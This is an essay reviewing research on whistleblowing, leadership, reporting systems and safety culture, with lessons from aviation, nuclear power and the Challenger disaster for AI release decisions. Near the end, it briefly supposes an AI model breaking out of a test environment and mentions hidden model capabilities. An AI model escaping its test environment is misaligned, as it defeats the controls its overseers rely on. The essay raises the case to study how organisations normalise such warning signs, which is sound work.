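The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But two men's errors tended to be similar, so averaging their predictions removed less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. This supports the argument that adding model reviewers with different backgrounds is more useful than adding more of the same kind, although the engineers were predicting test scores, not looking for dangers.

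Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied when people check their work, using a coding test for applicants to research jobs at a large international economic organisation. They randomly varied whether a simple coding error that applicants could make would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the error when the result was unexpected.

If AI evaluators behave the same way, a test that wrongly finds a model safe will get less scrutiny than one that wrongly finds it dangerous, at least where everyone expects the model to pass. A company could guard against this by requiring the same checks for welcome results as for unwelcome ones. A general reminder to be careful would leave evaluators free to decide which results look suspicious.

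### Arguments that change a manager's mind

The engineers decided how to build a system, but not whether anyone should use it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, came closer to studying a release decision by randomly assigning business decision-makers to see different arguments about AI. According to their online appendix, 49% of participants in one part of the experiment and 40% in the other said they made such decisions at work or might do so.

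Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon AI in favour of human review. They also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. An argument that compared AI with the existing way of doing things had the opposite effect.

So a well-chosen argument can sway the decision-maker. But the warning about bias also worked when the AI system reduced gender and racial disparities and when engineers could have fixed its remaining problems. Some managers may have rejected a system that was fairer than the human reviewers who replaced it. Making decision-makers more cautious about every release would stop sound releases as well as dangerous ones.

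The chief executive of an AI company may react differently to the same test results depending on whether a briefing compares the model with rivals already on the market or describes its dangers on their own. Anthropic shows some awareness of this in its policy, which requires extra approval for a Risk Report that relies largely on such a comparison.

### What happens when a firm gets a dishonest leader

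In ordinary companies, it is hard to tell whether a dishonest boss corrupts the staff or dishonest people end up working together. d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017), in *Do leaders affect ethical conduct?*, separated the two by creating small firms in the laboratory and assigning leaders at random. Participants first had a chance to act dishonestly, which let the researchers identify leaders who had probably done so.

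These leaders were more likely to use the means available to them to encourage dishonesty among their followers, and firms with such a leader were more likely to misreport. Because leaders were randomly assigned to firms, the followers' own characters cannot explain the difference.

The relationships were weaker in a second experiment, in which the firms did not compete directly. This fits the two-company game, in which holding back puts a company at a disadvantage to its rival. It suggests that the character of an AI company's chief executive may matter most when a competitor is about to release a similar model, which is also when the board has the least time to correct a bad decision.

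The social learning account also predicts that staff will raise more concerns after seeing a leader sacrifice something for safety. d'Adda and colleagues measured misreporting, but staff could stop lying in their own reports and still keep quiet about a manager's mistake. The leaders in their experiment also actively pushed followers towards dishonesty, so it does not show how much followers would have learned from watching alone.

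Teams can also influence their leaders. Grosch, Mueller, Rau and colleagues (2025) studied dishonesty among team leaders, and a follow-up study indicated that women leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to do so. Women and men did not differ significantly in how they responded to leadership when the researchers assigned the role at random instead of letting people choose it. How a company selects its leaders may therefore affect how they behave. Replacing one executive may achieve little if the successor expects everyone else to cut corners.

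### Protecting people who report

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested whether protection against dismissal makes people more willing to report misconduct. They also examined how people then decide whether to take a report seriously.

They recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, for six versions of a game. In each of 30 rounds, the computer put participants into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. A round went as follows:

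1. The employer chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it brought 50 points but harmed the bystander.
2. The employee chose whether to file a report if the employer had broken the rule and whether to file one if not, and only then learned what the employer had done.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
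4. The employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points.

Half of the employees were more productive than the replacement the employer could hire, and half were less. Employers therefore had a financial reason to dismiss the less productive half, whether or not those employees had reported anything.

Employers retaliated even though dismissing a productive employee cost them money. Without protection, they dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported misconduct and only 1% of those who stayed silent. Productive employees still reported misconduct 64% of the time. They gained nothing from reporting, so many were apparently willing to accept a small loss to stop the harm.

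In the main comparison, any employee who filed a report became safe from dismissal, whether the report was true or false.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees reporting when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employees reporting when there was none | 14% | 38% |
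| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection produced more true reports, but also many more false ones, especially from employees who expected to lose their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of reports. More misconduct went undetected than before, and employers broke the rule no less often.

The payoffs help to explain why prosecutors lost interest. Investigating cost the prosecutor 10 points if the employer was guilty and 20 if the employer was innocent. Ignoring a report cost 20 points if the employer was guilty and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that the employer is guilty, investigating costs less on average when

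10p + 20(1 − p) < 20p

which means when p is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports concerned a guilty employer, so it paid to investigate. With protection the share fell to 58%, and a prosecutor who cared only about points did better to ignore a report.

Mechtenberg and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, employees got protection only if the prosecutor investigated their report. In the other, the investigation also had to confirm misconduct. The stricter condition cut false reports by less productive employees from 72% to 19%, while true reports stayed common. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions. They may not have realised how much more reliable the reports had become.

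In an earlier, more optimistic version of the paper, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote that stricter, "fact-based" protection reduced the harm that false claims did to investigation and deterrence. By 2020 they stressed that false claims could not fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance, and warned against copying the strict rule. Real investigations can take years, and an employee may have no job or income while waiting for proof.

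Protection worked somewhat better when Mechtenberg and colleagues changed the job market in the game. They made the replacement no more productive than the weaker employee, so employers had no financial reason to dismiss that employee. Protection then raised the share of real misconduct that was reported from about half to more than nine-tenths. Employers with a less productive employee also broke the rule less often, in 32% of rounds instead of 50%. False reports still rose, from around 5% to 61% among less productive employees and 48% among productive ones, and prosecutors again became less responsive.

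An AI company should probably expect fewer false reports than the game produced. Employees in the game lost nothing by reporting falsely, but a real employee who invents a danger may lose colleagues' trust and future job offers. Mechtenberg and colleagues make the same point about workplaces in general. Reports in the game also contained no evidence, while an evaluator at an AI company can attach test results that help the recipient tell a serious concern from a weak one.

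In another respect the game was easier than real life, because employees chose separately what to do if their employer was guilty and if it was innocent, so they never had to judge which was true. Someone who worries about a model usually can't be sure that it is dangerous, so many mistaken reports will be honest. Rules that punish false claims could also silence people with honest concerns.

The prosecutors' behaviour may be the most useful result for companies. A new reporting channel adds to the work of whoever receives the reports, and that person may start to discount them. A recipient who also answers to the executive who wants to release the model has a further reason to find the reports unconvincing. Krügel and Uhl (2023) warn in their title, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, that a channel may do harm if the company does not properly punish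 the misconduct reported through it.

### Paying people who report

Rewards can give whistleblowers something to gain from reporting, in addition to protection that limits what they can lose. But if money crowds out moral motives, paying people to report could make conscientious employees less willing to do it.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment on reporting law-breaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. They varied whether whistleblowers received money and whether they could expect other people to approve or disapprove of them. They found that financial rewards significantly increased whistleblowing and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from other people's judgement.

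Public judgement could encourage or discourage whistleblowing. Based on their results, Butler and colleagues recommend shielding whistleblowers from public and media attention when the harm to society is hard to see. Many dangers in AI models are hard to see before release because the harm has not happened yet and the evidence is technical. An engineer who goes public over an ambiguous test result may look disloyal or alarmist to people who cannot assess it. Left-leaning participants responded to the prospect of approval or disapproval, but right-leaning participants did not.

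Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that participants in Butler's experiment could not make false reports, employers could not retaliate, and nobody had to decide whether to investigate. False reports were the main problem they found, and a reward might attract them for the same reason that job protection did. Paying only for reports that an investigation confirms would reduce this risk, but the reward would then depend on the recipient's willingness to investigate.

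### Testing a real release decision

None of these experiments tested a team deciding on a real release under a deadline. The developers in the ACM experiment answered alone, with no colleague arguing that the model was ready. The machine learning engineers had a deadline for their homework, but working carefully did not delay anyone else's launch. In the whistleblowing game, participants met new partners every round, whereas an engineer who objects at work has to keep working with the same people.

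An AI company could run such an experiment on its own reviews. For example, it could randomly choose which review teams submit written opinions before the leader speaks, then count the concerns each team raises. But companies make too few release decisions to get results quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 77% in the share of reviews where someone objects, a company would need around 100 reviews. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, it would need nearly 800. At 20 reviews a year, that would take five years for the larger rise and about forty for the smaller one, and the company's models and staff would change greatly in the meantime.

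Staged reviews would be faster. Researchers could give real evaluators a test report with a deliberate flaw, set a short deadline and vary one condition at a time, such as whether a manager has already promised the model to a customer. Because the researchers would know where the flaw was, they could tell a sound objection from a false alarm, which is rarely possible with a real model. They could also include flawless reports to see whether a reminder or a code makes people more accurate or only more nervous. The consequences of delay would be hardest to reproduce, since participants who know that no product is waiting lose nothing by objecting.

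## Studies of other industries

Employees in other industries risked their careers, unlike participants in laboratory experiments, and some of the data on them cover thousands of workplaces over many years. The data lack random assignment, so if a company with an honest chief executive or a busy hotline behaves better, the reason may be something else. The most convincing studies compare places where a law changed with similar places where it did not.

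### Leaders and employees who speak up

Ng and Feldman's (2015) meta-analysis pooled 101 samples from earlier studies, with 29,620 people in total. Employees who rated their leader as more ethical tended to like their jobs more, perform better and do less to harm their employer. Trust in the leader explained part of the link. Bedi, Alpaslan and Green (2016) pooled 134 samples with 54,920 employees and found that followers of ethical leaders tended to behave more ethically themselves.

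As in Brown and colleagues' surveys, the same employee often rates both the leader and their own conduct or attitudes, so being content at work can raise both scores, however large the sample. Hoch and colleagues (2018) compared leadership styles across many studies and found that scores for ethical leadership rose and fell so closely with scores for transformational leadership, meaning the ability to inspire people towards change, that the ethical leadership scores added little to most predictions. Some of these surveys may measure whether people have a good boss more than whether that boss is ethical.

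In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied when employees take ideas for improvement to their managers, using data from 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more to managers they saw as open to suggestions, even after Detert and Burris accounted for differences in personality and job satisfaction. An inspiring leadership style was less consistently linked to speaking up. Openness seemed to work by making employees feel safe speaking up, and it mattered most for the best-performing employees.

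If the same holds at an AI company, the strongest evaluators will be the first to stop warning a dismissive manager. But a restaurant manager usually gives up little by accepting a suggestion, while a warning about a model can stop a launch. A manager who welcomes small suggestions may not welcome such a warning.

Leaders may also have the least influence on the employees who need it most. *Building a pipeline of ethical leaders*, from Smith School of Business, describes research by Maerz and Stackhouse in which ethical leadership mainly helped employees who were already inclined to be honest.

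### A code on paper and a code that managers enforce

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, drew on more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. They found that having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical choices, while strong enforcement of a code was associated with fewer of them.

The result fits the experiment in which the ACM code made no visible difference to software developers. It also explains why a company can truthfully report that every employee has signed its code without learning anything from it.

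*Good apples in good barrels* points out that the meta-analysis's conclusion about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, and argues that conscientious people respond more strongly to enforcement than others do. Causation may also be reversed, since people who break the rules and get away with it have good reason to describe the code as unenforced.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues unexpectedly found that several of the factors they examined predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's stated intentions. They suggest that some unethical choices are more impulsive than calculated. If so, experiments that ask developers how they would act in a hypothetical dilemma may understate the influence of the workplace.

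A company can also enforce a code only when somebody can recognise a violation. An auditor can establish whether a buyer took a gift from a supplier, but it is much harder to establish whether an evaluator read an ambiguous test result too generously. A company that punished honest errors of judgement would also teach its evaluators to put less in writing. An AI company can most easily enforce rules about the conduct surrounding these judgements, such as bans on deleting results, misreporting how a test was run or punishing a colleague who objected.

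### Hotlines and later lawsuits

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to offer employees an internal channel for reporting accounting problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million reports made through such systems at more than 1,000 companies. Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, while 54.9% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1%, or roughly 160,000, were about workplace safety.

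Companies with more whistleblower reports later had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. In *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* (2018), Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes from an earlier set of 1.2 million reports. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the reporting system, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one that used it more than five-sixths of the others did. The company that used it more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the next year and 6.9% fewer over three years. Its settlements were 8.9% lower in the next year and 20.4% lower over three.

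One explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them. Another is that well-run companies have both trusting employees and few lawsuits, and the hotline does little by itself. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines. Still, they count against the common view that fewer reports are better. A company can receive no reports because it never told employees about the hotline, yet Stubben and Welch met executives who said that receiving none was their goal.

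They also found that employees used the systems less at fast-growing firms and where the rules protected executives from shareholders. A low number of hotline reports at a young, fast-growing AI company with a founder in firm control is therefore not a reliable sign that the company has few problems.

### Protection that costs employers money

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. In 1970, only California's courts recognised an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, but by 1990 courts in 42 states did. The exception came to cover employees who claim compensation for an injury or blow the whistle.

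Because states adopted the exception at different times, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared states before and after adoption with states that had not yet adopted it. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11–13%. The fall began the year after a state adopted the exception and lasted for several years. The researchers attribute about 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994 to the exception.

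Laws that state legislatures passed for the same purpose were less effective. They had little consistent effect on average and clearly reduced injuries only where employers faced heavy penalties. The court-made rule let a dismissed employee sue for punitive damages, which can far exceed lost wages, but an employer that violated the anti-retaliation section of the federal workplace safety act faced no fine. In a 1990 survey, fewer than a tenth of federal safety inspectors thought that workers could definitely complain without fear.

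The result is more encouraging than that of Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory whistleblowing game, where false reports undermined job protection. A safety inspector can check whether a machine lacks a guard, so a false complaint achieves little. Employers also knew that a true complaint would probably hold up, so they had reason to fix the machine before anybody complained. Johnson and colleagues found that compliance with safety rules improved. Mechtenberg and colleagues' result may be the better guide for dangers that are as hard to verify as a hidden capability in an AI model.

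The fall in injuries was also much larger at unionised employers. Unions collect information about the law and help members file claims, and few employees would manage the process alone. The exception protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, so Johnson and colleagues' main estimate measures the combined effect of both protections.

Two other studies support the idea that people object more when they have less to lose. In the first, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less painful (a lower C in the earlier model of one person's choice to object) without changing how likely it is (q). Employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated at companies with weak internal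 controls and poor relations with staff, where retaliation was already more likely.

In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues studied state laws that let people quickly defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. Injuries fell at workplaces in states that adopted such laws, compared with the same companies' workplaces elsewhere. The reduction was larger where the law was stronger and in industries where workers change jobs easily.

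### Cash for information

Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower who brings a successful case receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) analysed more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the act between 1994 and 2012. Decisions by three appeals courts, made at different times, had raised the likely reward in some districts but not in others.

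Whistleblowers in the affected districts filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The evidence suggested that the additional cases were not the weak ones that critics of rewards predict. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined 3.2% more cases, and 3% more cases ended in a settlement. Dey and colleagues also did not find that whistleblowers became less likely to raise the matter inside the company first.

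Stubben and Welch's data give some reason to worry that rewards for reporting to a regulator lead people to bypass their company. The share of internal reports that concerned accounting fell after 2010, when a new law began to reward people who reported financial wrongdoing to the regulator. The evidence is weak, because the share can also fall when other kinds of internal report become more common.

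The lawsuits also describe what happened to employees who reported problems. By the employees' account, most companies ignored the problem, a tenth tried to cover it up and 6% opened an internal investigation. More than a third of the employees lost their jobs, and 21% described no retaliation. These figures cover only employees who went to court.

The whistleblowers fared better in later life than those figures suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position, and estimated that whistleblowing reduced long-term income by about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year. This estimate is rough because they inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than twenty years of that loss.

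An AI researcher who earns $500,000 and loses the same 8.6% would give up $43,000 a year, so $140,000 would cover little more than three years. A larger problem is that the reward is a share of money recovered from fraud. If a model has not yet hurt anyone, there is no money to recover, so a reward for reporting it would need some other basis, such as a fine for breaking a safety rule.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

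In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, then publish warnings that every airline can read.

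A pilot who reports also gains limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the pilot sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was unintentional;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unfit or unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

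NASA stamps the date on the part of the form that bears the pilot's name and returns it without keeping a copy. The pilot can later use that part as proof of having filed the report.

Confidentiality alone would make reporting less dangerous, but the waiver also gives pilots a reason to report, because only those who report receive it. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar. Reporting removes most of the punishment the pilot could otherwise face. It therefore serves both the pilot's own interest and safety, which is rare among the arrangements in this field.

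Denmark's experience shows how much protecting people who report incidents can increase reporting. In 2001, it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for incidents they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase cannot all be attributed to immunity, because the same law made it an offence not to report. It also does not necessarily mean that more incidents occurred, since many had presumably gone unreported before.

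An AI company could offer the same bargain to an engineer who accidentally connects a test environment to the internet. Unlike an ordinary hotline, aviation's system has an outside body that receives reports and shares the lessons with competitors. However, the immunity covers a pilot's own honest errors and was never meant for an employee who accuses an executive of taking too much risk. That employee needs the protections against retaliation described above.

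### What nuclear operators mean by safety culture

The term "safety culture" came into use through the International Atomic Energy Agency's first report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The agency's advisers later defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and give it the attention its significance warrants.

The causes of the Chernobyl accident went beyond the equipment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Soviet leaders had pressed the industry to build reactors faster and officials had played down the reactors' flaws. On the night of the accident, staff delayed a safety test for hours so that the plant could keep supplying electricity to factories trying to meet their quarterly quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising that the reactor was in a dangerous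 condition. The operators insisted afterwards that they had followed procedure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed nine traits of a good safety culture in a 2011 policy statement. They include a questioning attitude, prompt correction of problems, leaders whose decisions show a commitment to safety, and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The statement is not binding, so a plant does not break the law just by having a poor safety culture.

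Inspectors therefore judge culture by its effects. The commission bases inspectors at each plant, where they see daily work. When they find a fault, they also ask what behaviour contributed to it, for example whether staff knew of the problem and failed to record it. If unrelated faults keep having the same cause, the commission can ask the operator for a safety culture assessment, with surveys, interviews and focus groups. At a plant with serious problems, inspectors carry out their own review.

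The commission strengthened this part of its oversight after workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining was left to hold back the pressure. The commission's staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the plant run until February 2002. Signs of the leak had been accumulating for years, and people had become used to them.

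How well such assessments predict accidents remains uncertain. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed workers at almost every US nuclear site and found that sites with better scores had better safety performance at the time, but the link with later performance was less clear. An assessment may partly reflect trouble a plant is already having, which its inspectors would know about anyway.

### The Challenger launch decision

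On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and cold made the rubber slow to close a gap. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had the worst leak of hot gas through the joints so far. The forecast for the morning was far colder, so Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F.

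NASA's booster programme managers attacked the engineers' reasoning on a conference call. The engineers had no test that gave a safe minimum temperature, and the seals on another flight had leaked at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals best, could say only that colder was worse, because he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections without persuading the managers. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. The NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the dispute. Challenger broke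 apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. In earlier reviews, contractors had had to prove that a launch was safe. When the evidence is too thin to prove either, the decision depends on which one has to be proved. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later estimated, from data available before the launch, that the seals had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F. Even if they agreed on every fact, a manager who would delay only if disaster was likely would launch at 13%, while one who required good evidence that the risk was below 1% would not.

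The engineers also presented their evidence badly. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

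If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the commission could choose the dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the results. But nobody on the call had the full table. Consultation failed that night partly because the people with a well-founded concern had only a few hours to prepare an argument against managers who expected to launch.

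The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decisive errors came years before the launch decision. Under the original design, hot gas should never have touched the O-rings, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, found that the seal still had a margin of safety and classified the risk as acceptable. They then treated similar damage as normal, and each slightly worse case widened the range they accepted. By 1985 gas had burned past a first ring and damaged its backup. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. The people involved followed the rules for reviewing risks at each step.

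Others put more weight on pressure. McDonald's account, on which Kroll and colleagues draw, describes pressures at both NASA and Thiokol that kept the warnings from determining the decision. The disagreement affects which remedy would work. The threat of a penalty may deter executives who knowingly gamble to keep a customer, but it will not deter those who sincerely believe that a familiar anomaly is harmless, because they don't see themselves as gambling. They need someone who compares the current state with the original standard rather than with last month's.

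In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and NASA managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Investigators found that engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as engineers had before the Challenger launch in 1986.

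An AI company could slip in the same way. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment but does no damage, and the company adds a safeguard and carries on. The next escape will look like a known issue. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to dissent is not enough. The organisation also has to agree beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time.

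### Whether the methods transfer to AI companies

Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight differ from AI development in ways that affect nearly every method above. The most basic difference is that AI companies have no settled measure of safety. Campos and colleagues point to the FAA's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, which is fewer than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. They found no AI developer that states its acceptable risk in comparable terms. They want each company to set such a limit, for example a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, and then work out which safeguards to apply for which test results.

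Kroll and colleagues distrust numbers of this kind. Engineers often multiply the small probabilities of separate failures to get a tiny overall probability, but this calculation leaves out how parts interact and how people behave under pressure. Kroll and colleagues prefer a method by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers such probabilities unknowable. Analysts using it map who controls what in the whole system, including managers and regulators, and look for ways that control could fail.

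Companies can also be tempted to tamper with a number. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would endanger it, the bank's risk department changed the assumptions in the model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Campos and colleagues reasonably answer that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot tell what that level is. If the limit is stated, there is at least a record when someone changes it.

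AI companies also have few accidents to learn from. By a standard rule of thumb, after n trials without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. A hundred releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per release. Airlines avoid this problem because they make millions of flights a year. AI companies would have to rely on near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, so sharing reports, as aviation does, would be more useful to them than counting disasters.

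Fast product cycles leave AI companies less time for these practices. Nuclear inspectors can follow one plant for decades, while an AI model may be obsolete within months. Campos and colleagues reply that a company can do most of the work before the final training run, including setting limits and predicting which safeguards it will need. Only the measurements and the search for unforeseen dangers must wait for the finished model. That would ease the schedule, but people under pressure tend to cut work that isn't visible. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the vessel to sea sooner.

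Staff at AI companies are well paid and change jobs easily, which could strengthen or weaken their influence on release decisions. Kroll and colleagues note that leading experts can choose their employer and do move when they think a company is not serious about safety. That gives them bargaining power, and it fits Bozos and colleagues' finding that protected speech had more effect where workers change jobs easily. But an expert who leaves has no say in the company's next release decision. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may be easier to persuade.

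A company that copies every practice may not acquire the culture that makes them work. Kroll and colleagues discuss sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. For example, a company can appoint an official devil's advocate, but in experiments on group decisions, appointed critics had limited effect when others could see that their dissent was not genuine. A critic without independence, information or influence over the decision may make a review look thorough without improving it.

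Kroll and colleagues accept borrowing from other industries and reject the idea that AI is too new to learn from them. Their best example comes from the technology industry itself. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with managers in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once downtime reaches that limit, the team stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and they must explain the decision in a written review.

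This serves a purpose close to that of a safety framework, and it has changed the behavior of companies with strong reasons to ship. It works because downtime is easy to count and loses the company customers. But a dangerous model may bring in revenue for months before it harms anyone. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in this way, the commitment has to come from outside, through forces such as regulation.

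## Interviews and surveys of AI staff

Researchers and journalists have asked the people who build AI what happened after a particular employee raised a concern. Data on injuries and lawsuits can't show this, though they can show whether a workplace became safer.

The most detailed academic studies took place between 2019 and 2022. They are now dated, because most participants worried about biased or intrusive products, and AI companies had not yet published safety frameworks. But staff at the leading companies described some of the same obstacles in 2026.

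### What engineers object to and what they do about it

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on. In mid-2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. They had 17 years of coding experience on average, and not all of them worked on AI. Their most common concerns were military uses of their work (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

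Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by scope, which could be a bug, an intended feature, a whole product or the organisation's reason for existing. Concerns that challenged an organisation's established goals were harder to resolve.

One engineer had experienced both an easy and a hard case. At a time of well-publicised crane accidents, he reported a bug that affected crane safety. His colleagues investigated thoroughly and traced it to a data entry error. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded the coordinates of houses, which could wrongly deny their owners flood insurance. He suggested marking borderline houses for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

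In a release decision, an evaluator who reports a broken test is in a similar position to the engineer with the crane bug. One who thinks the company should not release the model at all is objecting to a whole product and can expect much more resistance.

Some engineers got their way by leaving ethics out of the argument. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Because the managers never had to consider the danger, they might have chosen face identification again once they had more staff.

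Others refused to do the work. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Some engineers quietly worked badly or slowly, which hid their objections from anyone who could act on them.

Resignation had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left, while another respondent who had turned down a contract said the company hired someone else. The outcome depended partly on how hard the person was to replace. One interviewee thought managers would take an ultimatum more seriously if they expected to lose many employees at once, but hardly anyone in the study had tried to organise colleagues.

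### What decides whether a concern counts

Two other studies focused on responsible AI, meaning work to keep AI products fair and accountable. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did this work in their own time. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), 21 of whom worked or had worked mainly on AI ethics. The researchers call such workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices without the authority to impose them.

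Most of the ethics entrepreneurs found product teams agreeable but had more trouble getting support from senior managers. One former engineer said that no vice-president would let an ethics team get in the way of a launch, because senior people had no incentive to help. Academics had publicly criticised one large technology company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues rarely came up at the company.

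A manager who agrees with a concern may still not act on it. In Widder and colleagues' study, an engineer objected to an app that would track employees everywhere, and proposed switching the tracking off when they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work. Some respondents also found it harder to challenge a boss they liked, and one interviewee found it easier to object while working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

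Reorganisations could also destroy support that had taken months to build, because ethics entrepreneurs relied on personal relationships with engineers and product managers. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three different bosses in three months.

Concerns also carried more weight when staff could quantify them. Companies judged product teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and few had a comparable measure of harm. The intern's job was to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Rakova and colleagues found the same lack of suitable measures, though some of their interviewees thought misleading measures were a greater threat than missing ones.

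Safety frameworks have partly solved this problem. An evaluator at OpenAI can now point to the company's own capability thresholds, which people in the older studies could seldom do. But an evaluator with a concern outside the three areas that OpenAI tests may still have no number to cite.
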